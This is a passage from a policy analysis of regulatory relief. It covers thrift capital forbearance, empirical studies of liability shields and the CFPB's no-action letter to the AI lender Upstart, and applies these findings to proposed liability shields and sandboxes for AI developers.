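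In early 1986 other districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners to the Dallas office for an intensive six-week inspection, and the extra risk-taking stopped. Commercial banks in the same states, which had different supervisors, showed no such pattern, so the local economy probably does not explain the thrifts' behavior. The published version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), adds that the affected thrifts were more likely to fail and that their failures cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close them.

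The Dallas case resembles one in which a regulator keeps a rule but stops checking whether firms follow it. But it happened after the board had cut the capital requirement everywhere, so it shows how weak supervision affects thrifts with very little capital. Well-capitalised firms might have responded less.

Sharma studied the end of another kind of relief. Until 1989, FSLIC gave nearly 70% of failed thrifts money to stay open. The new Resolution Trust Corporation could only close or sell failed thrifts, so these rescues fell from 158 in 1988 to three in 1989 and none after that. Sharma compared thrifts owned by shareholders with mutual thrifts, which were owned by their depositors. Shareholders now stood to lose their entire investment if their thrift failed, while deposit insurance still protected the owners of mutual thrifts up to the insured limit.

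After the change, shareholder-owned thrifts moved money into securities, which were safer than most loans. Sharma estimates that they would otherwise have lent over $2 billion more to businesses and on apartment buildings. Their construction lending rose slightly, so they did not become more cautious in every way. Mutual thrifts barely changed, because they had not been taking excessive risks. This may be one reason Benston and Carhill found so many troubled thrifts behaving sensibly.

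The regulator had also made it easier for shareholders to own thrifts, which was the riskier form of ownership. Before April 1982, a federally chartered thrift with shareholders needed at least 400 of them, and no shareholder could own more than 10%. The board dropped these limits and let new owners contribute land instead of cash. Property developers were among those who bought or founded thrifts. Shareholder-owned thrifts made up 21% of the industry in 1981 and 38% in 1986, when they held 64% of its assets. Regulatory relief therefore affected who ran thrifts as well as what the existing owners did.

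### Savings banks that got relief and supervision together

Mutual savings banks had the same problem as thrifts in the early 1980s, because they also held long-term mortgages that paid low rates. The FDIC gave some of them relief under the same 1982 Act by accepting certificates that counted as capital, much like those FSLIC used.

The FDIC attached more conditions, though. It restricted the savings banks' growth, made less use of lenient accounting, and closed banks it considered beyond saving. Some of the survivors later made bad investments and failed, but according to the FDIC, the cost was small compared with that of the thrifts. The FDIC is describing its own record, but the national commission on the thrift crisis also judged the FDIC's relief more successful. Economists say that, in theory, a regulator should help firms that fail because of a shock to the whole economy and close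 those that fail through bad management. Sharma found that the bank regulator's decisions about failing banks in the 1980s fit this advice and the thrift regulator's did not, which gives the FDIC's account some independent support.

The two groups differed. FSLIC's losses were at least four times its reserves, while the FDIC had about $11 billion in funds and faced losses of roughly the same size, so it could afford to be strict. The savings banks it insured were also mutuals at first, and mutual thrifts took fewer risks under either regulator. In the later 1980s many savings banks in New England converted to shareholder ownership, and their lending added to a property boom and bust there.

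### Insolvency, insurance, new powers and weak supervision

Capital relief was only one of several things that could have made thrifts reckless. Interest rates had wiped out thrifts' capital before most of the relief began, and this insolvency gave their owners a reason to gamble. Relief kept that reason in place for much longer. Thrifts that the government dealt with in 1981 had been insolvent for about five months on average and cost 5.5% of their assets. By 1988 the average was 42 months and the cost was 31%. Some of this increase may have occurred because regulators left the hardest cases until last.

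Deposit insurance had existed for thrifts since 1934 and had rarely caused trouble. Only 143 insured thrifts failed in the 45 years before 1980, at a total cost of $306 million. Insurance became dangerous once thrifts were insolvent, because savers kept depositing money in firms they would otherwise have abandoned. In Texas, insolvent thrifts bid so hard for deposits that even sound banks had to pay about half a percentage point more in interest than banks elsewhere.

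The new powers let insolvent thrifts take large risks quickly, which was hard to do when they could only make home loans. The FDIC thinks loans to property developers were most likely the main cause of failures after 1982. But every federally chartered thrift had the same powers, and those outside the Dallas district used them less, so the power to make risky loans did more damage where nobody was checking.

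Supervision was weak everywhere, even before the Dallas office lost its staff. In 1984 the board paid its examiners an average of $24,775, while the FDIC paid its examiners $32,505. Until 1987 thrift examiners could not force a thrift to promptly set aside money for loans likely to go bad.

No study isolates the effect of the capital relief from these other factors. Hundtofte's study comes closest, but his measure of forbearance includes differences in supervision. The savings banks' experience suggests that a capital waiver need not be ruinous if the regulator limits growth and can close firms that fail to recover. The thrift record is therefore strong evidence against giving insolvent firms relief and then letting them expand unsupervised at public risk, but much weaker evidence about waivers for solvent firms under close supervision.

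### The 1991 rules on prompt corrective action

Congress responded with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, which limits regulators' freedom to wait. Its rules on prompt corrective action require a regulator to step in as a bank or thrift's capital falls, and to choose the method of closure that costs the insurance fund least. According to DeGennaro and Thomson, an institution was undercapitalised if its tangible capital fell below 4% of its assets, and could not normally keep operating below 2%.

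Under the old approach, the regulator acted only after a thrift's capital was gone, if it acted at all. Setting the trigger above zero capital means the owners still have something to lose when the regulator steps in, and some capital remains to pay for closing the firm. It also makes delay harder for officials who would rather leave the problem to a successor.

A 2% trigger may be too low. Kane and Yu argue that the trigger should equal the insurer's cost of disposing of a failed firm. DeGennaro and Thomson put the legal and administrative cost of early closure at 0.5% of assets, which a 2% trigger would easily cover. But if disposal costs 9%, the lower of the two rates in Kane and Yu's totals, the insurer loses 7% of the firm's assets even when the regulator acts on the day the firm reaches the trigger.

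The trigger also depends on honest accounts. If the same rule had applied in 1984 to the capital that thrifts reported to the board, hundreds of insolvent thrifts would have looked solvent, and many could have stayed open.

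## What studies find when firms are shielded from lawsuits

Relaxed capital rules made thrifts riskier, at least where nobody was supervising them closely. A liability shield instead leaves the rules alone and stops victims from suing. Several economists have measured what people did after a court or legislature created one, and their results are mixed. After a 1998 ruling protected parent companies from some clean-up costs, their subsidiaries put more toxic waste into the ground. But accidents fell after a 1994 law protected the makers of old aircraft. Military doctors order far fewer tests for patients who cannot sue, and those patients do not seem to fare worse.

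Much of the difference depends on whether the shielded party could still have prevented the harm.

### Parent companies and toxic waste

The Superfund law of 1980 lets the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make polluters clean up contaminated sites, including sites that closed long ago. A clean-up costs $43 million on average and can bankrupt the company that ran the site. If that company is a subsidiary, the EPA may try to collect from its parent.

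Until 1998, a parent company's liability for a subsidiary's pollution depended on which federal court circuit the plant was in. Some circuits held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Others held it liable only in unusual cases, such as when it had used the subsidiary to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form or had run the polluting plant itself.

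The ruling gave parent companies new protection in circuits with about half of the country's reporting plants and changed much less elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003. They compared newly protected plants with plants that had the same parent, or used the same chemicals, but were in circuits where parent companies already had protection. In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants' toxic releases to the ground rose by about 5–9% relative to the others.

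The extra waste seems to have come from plants taking less care. Newly protected plants became 15–17% less likely to change their production processes to cut pollution, for example by modifying equipment. Their output and employment did not measurably change.

The ruling left the subsidiary liable, so it should have mattered only where the subsidiary might be unable to pay. Suppose new equipment costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $43 million clean-up by five percentage points, which saves $2.15 million on average. A parent liable for the whole sum would buy the equipment. If the parent is protected and the subsidiary has only $10 million, the two companies together can lose at most $10 million, so the equipment saves them only $500,000 on average and they don't buy it. A subsidiary with $43 million would still buy it.

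Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, while those with better payment records showed no reliable increase. The increase was larger where the parent was close to financial distress. Among publicly traded companies, the increase came from those whose executives gained most from swings in the share price.

The ruling may also have made subsidiaries less able to pay. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. A parent that no longer has to cover a subsidiary's clean-up costs has less reason to keep the subsidiary well funded.

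Other explanations fit the evidence less well. In the same circuits, plants without a parent company, which the ruling did not affect, did not release more waste. Releases to air and water, which Superfund mostly does not cover, did not clearly change either.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Plants report their own releases, although an EPA audit found the figures accurate to within 3% in most industries. Nearly 85% of the records show no releases to the ground, so the estimated effect depends partly on how the statistical method handles zeros. The newly protected plants had been doing more than the others to cut pollution before the ruling, and some of that gap might have closed without it. The study measures pounds of waste, not how many people became ill.

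### Makers of old aircraft

Cessna, Beech and Piper, the three main American makers of small planes, had all been in business since around 1930, and thousands of planes from that decade were still flying in the 1990s. Victims of a crash could sue the maker no matter how old the plane was. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes because of the lawsuits, and Piper went bankrupt.

Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which bars most claims against the maker of a plane with fewer than 20 seats once the plane is 18 years old. About two thirds of small planes were already that old when the law took effect. All three companies soon resumed production.

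Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the 1994 law, allowing for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. They found that the law cut an older plane's yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. Following planes that turned 18 after 1994 gave almost the same figure. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987 and found no effect. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15%, but there were too few accidents to rule out chance. The main estimate in the final version of the study, published in 2012, is 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by Tabarrok on his own blog, Marginal Revolution.

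The makers could hardly take less care in response to the shield, because they had built these planes at least 18 years earlier. Pilots and owners now had a stronger reason to take care, since they could no longer recover their losses from the maker. They retired some old planes and flew much less at night. Planes that crashed because of weather should resemble the whole fleet better than other crashed planes do. Among these, more had passed an inspection in the past year and more pilots had filed a flight plan.

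Some of the fall in accidents came from people flying less. The study counts accidents per plane, not per hour in the air, and an owner who gives up a plane is safer but loses the use of it. The evidence on serious accidents is also unsettled. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents fell, and they fell by almost 100%, which Helland and Tabarrok considered too much. A fall in only minor accidents is hard to reconcile with their estimate that the law would prevent 58 deaths in a year like 1993. The final version instead reports declines in both minor and major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure.

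The study also cannot show how the shield affects the design of new planes, though the effect is probably small. A maker remains liable for a new plane's first 18 years. At 8% interest, a company can cover a dollar of damages due in 18 years by setting aside 25 cents today, so the claims the law removes would matter little in a design decision. A shield that applied from the first day of sale would remove much more of the incentive to design safely.

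Congress also let the people least able to protect themselves keep their right to sue. According to AVweb's *GARA*, these are people who were not aboard the plane, including anyone it hits on the ground. The shield also does not apply if the maker knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, or concealed information from it.

### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

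Active-duty members of the US armed forces who receive bad care from a military doctor on a base cannot sue the doctor or the government. Spouses and children who receive the same care can sue. Anyone in the military's health system can sue over bad care at a civilian hospital.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to study hospital stays between 2003 and 2013. They measured the gap in treatment between military and civilian hospitals for active-duty patients. They then subtracted the same gap for patients who could sue in both places, to account for any general differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied what happened when 15 base hospitals closed or became clinics, which sent more active-duty patients to hospitals where they could sue.

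Both methods suggested that immunity reduced spending on a hospital stay by about 5%. Most of the reduction came during diagnosis. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing. The study found no evidence that they were more likely to die or return to hospital.

These results do not prove that immunity was harmless. Only 0.47% of patients died within 90 days, so even a 10% rise in deaths would mean about one more for every 2,100 stays, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Active-duty patients are also healthier than most people. Their doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, so they have less to gain from ordering extra tests and might respond differently to immunity.

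*Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023) gives some reason for caution. It found that births away from military bases had notably better outcomes, with slightly more spending. But many of the mothers were military family members who could sue in either place, so immunity may not explain the difference.

Doctors in the 2019 study took less care, but the spending they cut may have done little for safety. A drop in care matters only if the lost care was worth having. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that is almost certain to find nothing, and a shield that ends this habit saves money without hurting anyone.

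The Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* (2023) describes a process the military has since created for service members to claim compensation for malpractice without a lawsuit. Such a process can pay victims but leave the doctor's own incentives largely unchanged.

### Two reforms with opposite effects on births

Limiting liability can increase or reduce care, depending on how lawmakers do it. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) studied American birth records from 1989 to 2001, when states were changing their malpractice laws in different ways and at different times.

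Doctors performed more caesarean sections after some states capped damages for pain, suffering and other losses that have no market price. The theory of defensive medicine predicts the opposite, since doctors with less to fear from lawsuits should perform fewer unnecessary procedures. But a caesarean is major surgery that can injure a mother who did not need it, and a cap reduces the damages she could win by suing. Healthcare Economist's *Tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008) quotes a passage reporting that complications also rose, though only "in some specifications".

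Other states changed the rule of joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault. Suppose a court awards $1 million for a baby's injury and finds the doctor 80% at fault and the hospital 20%. Under the old rule, the family could collect the full $1 million from the hospital, which usually has more money, and the doctor might pay little. If each party owes only its own share, the hospital pays $200,000 and the family must pursue the doctor for the other $800,000. The reform protects the hospital but can increase the doctor's liability, and the doctor makes most of the decisions during the birth. Currie and MacLeod found that such reforms reduced both caesareans and complications.

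Both kinds of reform had weaker effects on high-risk births, where doctors have less choice about how to handle the delivery. This supports the idea that the reforms worked by changing doctors' decisions.

The main weakness is that states chose their own reforms. A state where malpractice claims were rising may have been more likely to pass a cap, and its doctors may already have been changing how they worked.

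### Liability and new products

Supporters of liability shields worry less about careless firms than about lawsuits keeping useful products off the market. Their best evidence comes from medical implants. Implant makers buy plastics and other materials from large chemical companies. Implants are usually a tiny market for these companies, so they may stop supplying it if injured patients start suing.

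Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a period when companies supplying polymers for medical implants faced a sharply higher risk of being sued. Innovation in implants fell a great deal relative to other medical technology. The suppliers' own patenting of new polymers did not change significantly, which makes sense if they had many other customers. The harm therefore fell on companies further down the supply chain and on any patients who would have benefited from the implants that were never developed.

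Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects suppliers of implant materials from most of these lawsuits. A supplier can still be liable if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material failed to meet the agreed specifications. The implant maker remains liable, and the FDA still reviews implants.

Lawsuits can also discourage a company from launching products it has already developed. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) followed leading medical device makers and found that after someone sued a company, both it and its competitors in the same device category introduced fewer new products. They found no such effect in other categories and no slowdown in patenting, so these companies seem to have kept inventing while becoming more reluctant to launch new products.

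Both studies show that liability has a drawback, but neither measures injuries. Some of the missing products would have helped patients, and others may have been dangerous ones that liability is supposed to keep off the market.

### Three tests for when a shield reduces care

For any proposed shield, the studies suggest asking whether the shielded party can still prevent the harm, whether victims can protect themselves, and what other pressure the shielded party would still face to act safely.

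| Shield | Could the shielded party still prevent the harm? | Could victims protect themselves? | Other pressure that remained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of polluting subsidiaries | Yes, by paying for cleaner equipment | Hardly | EPA waste rules, the subsidiary's own liability | Less prevention, more waste |
| Makers of old aircraft | Very little | Yes | FAA rules, lawsuits by people on the ground | Fewer accidents |
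| Military doctors | Yes | Hardly | Supervision by hospitals and the profession | Fewer tests, no clear harm |
| Doctors in states with damage caps | Yes | Only partly | Same supervision, other damages | More caesareans, perhaps more complications |
| Suppliers of implant materials | Only partly | Hardly | Implant maker's liability, FDA review | Effect on safety unknown |

The factor that best explains the different results is whether firms could still control the harm when their liability fell. The aircraft makers had finished their work decades earlier, so the shield could hardly reduce the care they took. The parent companies could still decide whether to pay for new equipment, and fewer of them did so once they were shielded.

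When firms take less care, whether anyone makes up for it depends on how well victims can protect themselves. A pilot who cannot sue can choose not to fly at night, for example, but someone who drinks from a well near a leaking landfill may not know about the danger.

A regulator can replace liability only if it monitors the same harm and can see what precautions the firm has taken. The *Bestfoods* ruling left in place the EPA's detailed rules on how working plants must store and dispose of hazardous waste, yet pollution still rose. Those rules come from a law meant for plants that are still operating and can pay for their own clean-ups, whereas the ruling concerned companies that could not pay.

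The tests do not fully explain the medical studies. Military doctors and doctors in states with damage caps had similar supervision and similar control over the outcome. The results may differ because lawsuits had been making the doctors do different things. Fear of missing a diagnosis leads to extra scans, most of which do little harm, while fear of injuring a mother discourages needless surgery. The tests help predict whether a firm will take less care, but predicting whether people will get hurt also requires knowing which precautions the firm would drop.

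There are only a handful of studies, so other explanations could fit the same results. The tests also fit the cases more easily because the outcomes helped suggest them. But the tests follow from the theory of liability as well as from the cases, and applying them leads to different conclusions for different AI products.

### An AI developer whose system harms strangers

Suppose someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, and patients die. The developer chose how to train the model, which requests it should refuse and when to release it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also watch for abuse and cut off the attacker. The developer is much more like the parent company deciding whether to buy cleaner equipment than the company that built a plane in 1970.

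A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download gives up most of this control on the day of release. A shield for models already in circulation would resemble the aircraft law and might reduce care very little. A shield that developers knew about in advance would be quite different, because it would affect what they chose to build and publish.

Dean Ball compares AI developers to phone companies. By the same reasoning, developers resemble suppliers of implant materials, since both sell a general input that other companies turn into products. The comparison is fair for some harms. If a business connects a model to its payment system without any checks, the business could probably have prevented the resulting loss more cheaply than the developer. But the comparison is weaker for harms a developer could prevent by training its model to refuse, because a chemical company cannot build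 a similar safeguard into its plastic to keep it out of badly designed implants.

The patients in the example could not have protected themselves. They may never have heard of the developer or chosen to use its product. The aircraft law still let people in this position sue, but Illinois's SB 3444 had no such exception, although most victims of the disasters it covered would probably be bystanders. Users can do more to protect themselves. For example, a lawyer who knows that the developer will not pay for a false citation has a good reason to check every citation before filing it. A shield that covered only users' own losses would therefore be easier to defend than one that also covered harm to other people.

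To put other pressure on an AI developer, a regulator would need to know how the developer tests its models and be able to stop a release. Rules that only require the developer to publish a safety plan would leave many of its choices unchecked. The *Bestfoods* evidence suggests that firms shielded from liability use such freedom to save money.

Judging by these studies, a shield for harm to strangers would probably reduce a developer's care, but the size of the reduction is much harder to predict. The 5–9% rise in pollution followed a fairly narrow change, which protected one company from the debts of another, and subsidiaries that could pay their own debts barely responded. A shield for the developer itself would also affect rich firms. Executives' pay could add to the effect, since many AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or options, which gain the most from a big success.

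A large company might also shield itself from lawsuits by running a risky trial through a subsidiary with few assets. Parent companies are generally not liable for their subsidiaries' debts, so victims would recover little even if the law preserved their right to sue. A regulator approving the trial could prevent this by requiring the parent to guarantee the subsidiary's debts.

The evidence from births suggests a milder alternative to shielding firms from lawsuits, which is to make each company in the supply chain pay only for its own share of the harm. A rich developer would still pay for its own mistakes, but not for its customer's. The customer might also take more care, provided it had enough money to be worth suing. If it did not, the victim would bear the customer's share.

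### Permanent shields and temporary relief

These studies provide limited evidence about AI testing because most of the shields were permanent and covered products or activities that people had understood for decades. Relief for an AI test may last two years and cover a system that nobody understands well.

A short shield should affect some precautions much less than a permanent one. Suppose a safer design costs $1 million and prevents $200,000 of damages a year for ten years. A developer that had to pay those damages would save $2 million by choosing the safer design. If a shield covered only the first two years, the developer would still save $1.6 million, which is more than the design costs. Under a permanent shield, it would save nothing in damages, so liability would give it no reason to choose the safer design.

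That calculation assumes that the developer must decide at the start whether to add the safeguard. If it could add the safeguard later at the same cost, it would do better to wait until the shield was about to expire, leaving the people in the test unprotected until then. Precautions with monthly costs, such as staff who monitor how people use the system, are the easiest to drop. A developer with a two-year shield could go without them for the whole two years.

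The shield's effect also depends on whether it covers only harm that happens during the test or any harm that results from what the developer did during the test. Harm can come much later than the conduct that caused it. The EPA often pursues companies over waste they buried decades earlier, and a model that people download during a test could still cause harm long after the test ends. Under the broader wording, a two-year shield would permanently cover every decision the developer made in those two years.

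The most encouraging result is weaker evidence for AI systems because they are new. Helland and Tabarrok warn that people might not respond to other liability shields by becoming more careful, since aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a great deal of safety information. A pilot in 1994 could consult decades of accident reports about the same model of plane, but someone who tries an experimental AI system has no such record. Often the trial is meant to find out what goes wrong.

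## What no-action letters and financial sandboxes show

Unlike a liability shield, a no-action letter leaves victims free to sue. Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess loan applications, held such letters from 2017 to 2022, and its case is the closest finance has come to a supervised test of an AI system. The regulator received years of data under the letters, but Upstart gave up its protection when the regulator wanted time to review a big change to the model. Financial sandboxes offer weaker evidence about how careful firms are, because researchers have mostly measured how much money the firms raised and have hardly studied what happened to their customers.

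### How a no-action letter works

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has issued no-action letters for decades. A firm's lawyer writes to the SEC's staff, describes a planned transaction, names the rule it might break and argues that the transaction would comply. If the staff accept the argument, they reply that they would not recommend enforcement action on those facts. The SEC publishes the letters, and lawyers for other firms study them to predict how the staff would treat similar plans.

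The reply depends on the facts in the request, so a firm that leaves out something important has little protection. It comes from staff, and the commissioners can still disagree. It does not bind private plaintiffs or other agencies, because the SEC can only promise not to use its own powers. In 1993, for example, shareholders sued Wal-Mart to get a proposal on the ballot for its annual meeting that asked the company to report on its equal employment policies. SEC staff had told Wal-Mart they would not object if it left the proposal off, but the court ordered the company to include it.

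Donna Nagy's 1998 article *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* found that judges disagreed about how much weight to give the SEC staff's views in these letters. It did not examine whether firms that received letters took more risks. The letters would be a poor sample for studying this, because a lawyer who expects a refusal can withdraw the request or not make one.

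### What the CFPB promised Upstart

The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, adopted its own no-action policy in 2016, and Upstart received the first letter in September 2017. Upstart runs an online platform where banks and other lenders make personal loans. Its model uses applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history.

That raised a question under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Regulators at the time held that a lender could break the law unintentionally, through what lawyers call disparate impact. A lender risked a violation if a neutral-looking criterion turned away more people from a protected group, unless the criterion served a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory method could reasonably meet. Upstart (2020) complained that regulators expected statistical tests for disparate impact but had never settled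 which results would count as a violation for an AI model.

Upstart's *Request for a No-Action Letter* (2017) had to describe how the product worked and on what terms lenders would offer it. Staff at the CFPB (2017) replied that they had "no present intention" to recommend action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over its model. The letter covered only Upstart, and staff added that it was not a waiver or a safe harbor and did not bind courts or other agencies. According to Manatt's *New From the CFPB*, some in the industry had hoped for more detail about what the CFPB would allow.

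When the CFPB (2020) renewed the letter in November 2020, it made a firmer promise and attached more duties.

| Term | 2017 letter | 2020 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Staff did not intend to recommend action | The CFPB would not act |
| Could Upstart rely on it? | It did not bind the CFPB | Upstart could "reasonably rely" on it |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Any reason, at the staff's discretion | Whatever served the policy's purposes, such as a breach, poor performance or a change in the law |
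| Action over past conduct | Possible if the facts were wrong or Upstart broke a condition | Only if a breach of the terms caused substantial injury |
| Length | Three years | Three years |
| Main duties | Regular reports on lending and compliance | Advance notice of significant model changes, bias tests, research into fairer models, access to testing code |

The letter protected the lender only from the CFPB's own charges of breaking fair lending law, though the CFPB's announcement ending the arrangement described it as "immunizing the lender" from such charges. Borrowers can still sue under that law, and the CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) confirms that such a letter cannot bind them or the states.

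### The results Upstart reported

Upstart sent the CFPB information about its model every quarter. Some of it compared the model's decisions with those that a hypothetical traditional model, using ordinary credit data and no machine learning, would have made about the same applicants. *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*, which the CFPB released in 2019, reported that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model and charged 16% less interest on average. People with fairly weak credit scores, between 620 and 660, were about twice as likely to get a loan.

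Upstart reported in its 2020 application that in 2019 its model approved 44% more people than the traditional model, at interest rates 4.79 percentage points lower. The company calculated all these results itself, and the CFPB did not replicate the ones it released.

Even if the figures are right, they measure the model's effect, not the letter's. Upstart launched its platform in 2014, three years before it had any letter, and had released nine major versions of the model by late 2020. Measuring the letter's effect would require knowing what Upstart would have done without one. The CFPB has said that other companies had similar models, so they could have served as a comparison, but it published results only from Upstart.

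The CFPB also reported in 2019 that Upstart's tests had found no disparities by race, sex or age that required further analysis. The plan called for further analysis only if Upstart's model produced greater disparities than the traditional one. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and a new one approves 50% and 25%. Approvals rise by a quarter in both groups, so the new model looks no worse than the traditional one, yet Black applicants are still half as likely as white applicants to be approved.

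### What the outside monitor found

The Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, objected to Upstart's use of educational data. Under an agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), Upstart hired the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor to test whether the model disadvantaged any protected group and, if so, whether a fairer model could predict repayment as well.

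In its second report, in November 2021, Relman Colfax found "statistically and practically significant" gaps in approval between Black and white applicants. The monitor had not adjusted the gaps for legitimate differences in creditworthiness, so they did not by themselves prove a violation, but they did lead it to search for alternative models. By September 2022 it had found one that would have reduced the gap and would probably have been workable. But Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor could only recommend repeating the analysis on the new version.

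The final report came out in March 2024. The monitor, Relman Colfax, found no quantitative evidence that any variable acted as a close stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. It also found no disparities in price, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), and Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations.

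However, Upstart rejected the fairer model, and the two sides never agreed on how to judge whether such a model performed well enough. Relman Colfax wanted the comparison to account for uncertainty, since nobody can know exactly how well a model will predict future defaults. A very small loss of measured accuracy would then not automatically rule out an alternative.

The no-action letter is a poor explanation for Upstart's refusal. The letter removed the threat of CFPB action for discrimination, but it ended in June 2022, and the monitor reported the alternative model that September. The CFPB was therefore free to act against Upstart when the company turned the recommendation down.

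### Why Upstart gave up its protection

On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add many new variables to a model that had used more than 800 in 2020. The CFPB asked for more time to review the change. Upstart then applied to have its no-action letter expire early, on May 30, because it wanted to respond quickly to market changes. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter, and ended it in June. In its order, the CFPB also mentioned "the risk that the public could misconstrue" what the letter had meant.

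The letter had almost 18 months left, so Upstart evidently valued a faster update more than the remaining protection. Once the letter ended, the CFPB could again bring a case over the model, but Upstart no longer had to give it advance notice of changes or send it test results, just as Upstart was making a large change.

Any voluntary exchange of relief for oversight has this weakness. Suppose a letter saves a developer $2 million in legal risk, but a three-month review would delay an update worth $1 million a month. The developer would be $1 million better off leaving, and it is most likely to leave when it has a valuable change that the regulator has not yet examined. Dean Ball's scheme, in which private certifiers would offer immunity from some lawsuits, could give developers a stronger reason to stay because that protection would be worth more to them. A regulator could also require developers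 to keep reporting after the relief ends.

The letter changed how much Upstart told the government and which tests it had to run, but its effect on how carefully Upstart made lending decisions is unknown. Upstart reported that defaults stayed at or below the level its model predicted, which is reassuring about credit risk but not about discrimination.

The letter may have helped Upstart's business more than it changed its model. The CFPB's 2025 policy statement notes that Upstart became a market leader after 2017, and that some observers seem to have taken the letter as a sign that the model was lawful. Upstart's shares began trading on December 16, 2020, 16 days after the renewal, and in 2021 its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. The company must have been preparing to sell shares well before the renewal, so the timing is weak evidence that the letter helped. But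 if investors or banks did read the letter as approval, the relief may have led them to check the model less carefully themselves.

### The CFPB's policy since 2022

The CFPB abandoned its no-action policy in 2022 and issued a stricter one in January 2025. The new version aimed at the problems it had seen with Upstart:

- The CFPB would not give a letter to a single firm, and would invite competitors to apply for the same relief.
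- Recipients could not advertise the letter.
- The public would have 60 days to comment on each application.
- A letter would last two years and end automatically if the firm materially changed its product without approval.

Automatic expiry when a product changes would stop a firm from using a letter for a product the regulator had never reviewed. But it would not keep the firm under observation after the change, and a developer that updates its model every few weeks might not find such a letter worth having.

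The policy lasted four months. The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew it in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but the CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page, which covers changes up to May 2026, mentions no replacement.

A lender like Upstart now has less need of a no-action letter. The CFPB announced in the same notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. In April 2026 it changed its lending rule to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. This removes, for every lender, the main uncertainty Upstart cited in 2020. The CFPB's stated reason was consistency with the statute, and it did not present the change as a lesson from Upstart's data. Lenders get this relief without applying for it, reporting results or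 testing for less discriminatory models, although states can still enforce their own laws.

### What researchers have measured in financial sandboxes

The CFPB ran a small sandbox alongside its no-action letters and had similar trouble with it. In December 2020 it approved a Payactiv product that advances workers part of their pay. It gave no other paycheck lender the same approval. The CFPB later found evidence that Payactiv's marketing misrepresented the approval as an endorsement, and told the company in June 2022 that it might end the approval. Payactiv then asked to end it, as Upstart had.

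The best evidence on sandboxes comes from the UK, where the Financial Conduct Authority admits firms in groups. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that had already entered with firms that entered later. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. Cornelli and colleagues attribute the extra funding to lower regulatory costs and to investors knowing more about firms that a regulator has examined.

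More capital could make a firm more careful, but the effect would be small for a small start-up. If a firm worth $10 million could cause $100 million of harm, a 15% increase in its wealth would raise the share of that harm it could pay for from 10% to 11.5%.

A firm's survival is a poor measure of safety. The firm may survive because its product works well, because investors keep funding it, or because the customers it harms never complain. Research on sandboxes has largely left out complaints, customers' losses and compensation, which would be more direct evidence of safety.

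The UK sandbox also combines several measures. The regulator can give a firm a restricted licence, individual guidance or a waiver, and it agrees safeguards for each test. A good result could come from the guidance and supervision even if the waivers did harm.

### Why comparing participants with other firms can mislead

Even if researchers did collect complaints and found fewer at sandbox firms than at firms the regulator had rejected, the sandbox could still have made firms less careful.

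In a hypothetical sandbox, 100 firms apply, all with the same number of customers. Half are careful and receive one complaint per 1,000 customers, and the other half are careless and receive five. The regulator can usually tell them apart, so it admits 40 careful firms and 10 careless ones. If the sandbox had no effect on complaints, the admitted firms would average 1.8 per 1,000 customers and the rejected firms 4.2. If regulatory relief doubled complaints at every admitted firm, their average would rise to 3.6, and the sandbox would still look safer than operating outside it.

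Firms' own choices can also bias the comparison against sandboxes, since the firms keenest to avoid a safeguard have the most reason to apply. Having to report problems that other firms can keep to themselves would also make sandbox firms look worse than they are.

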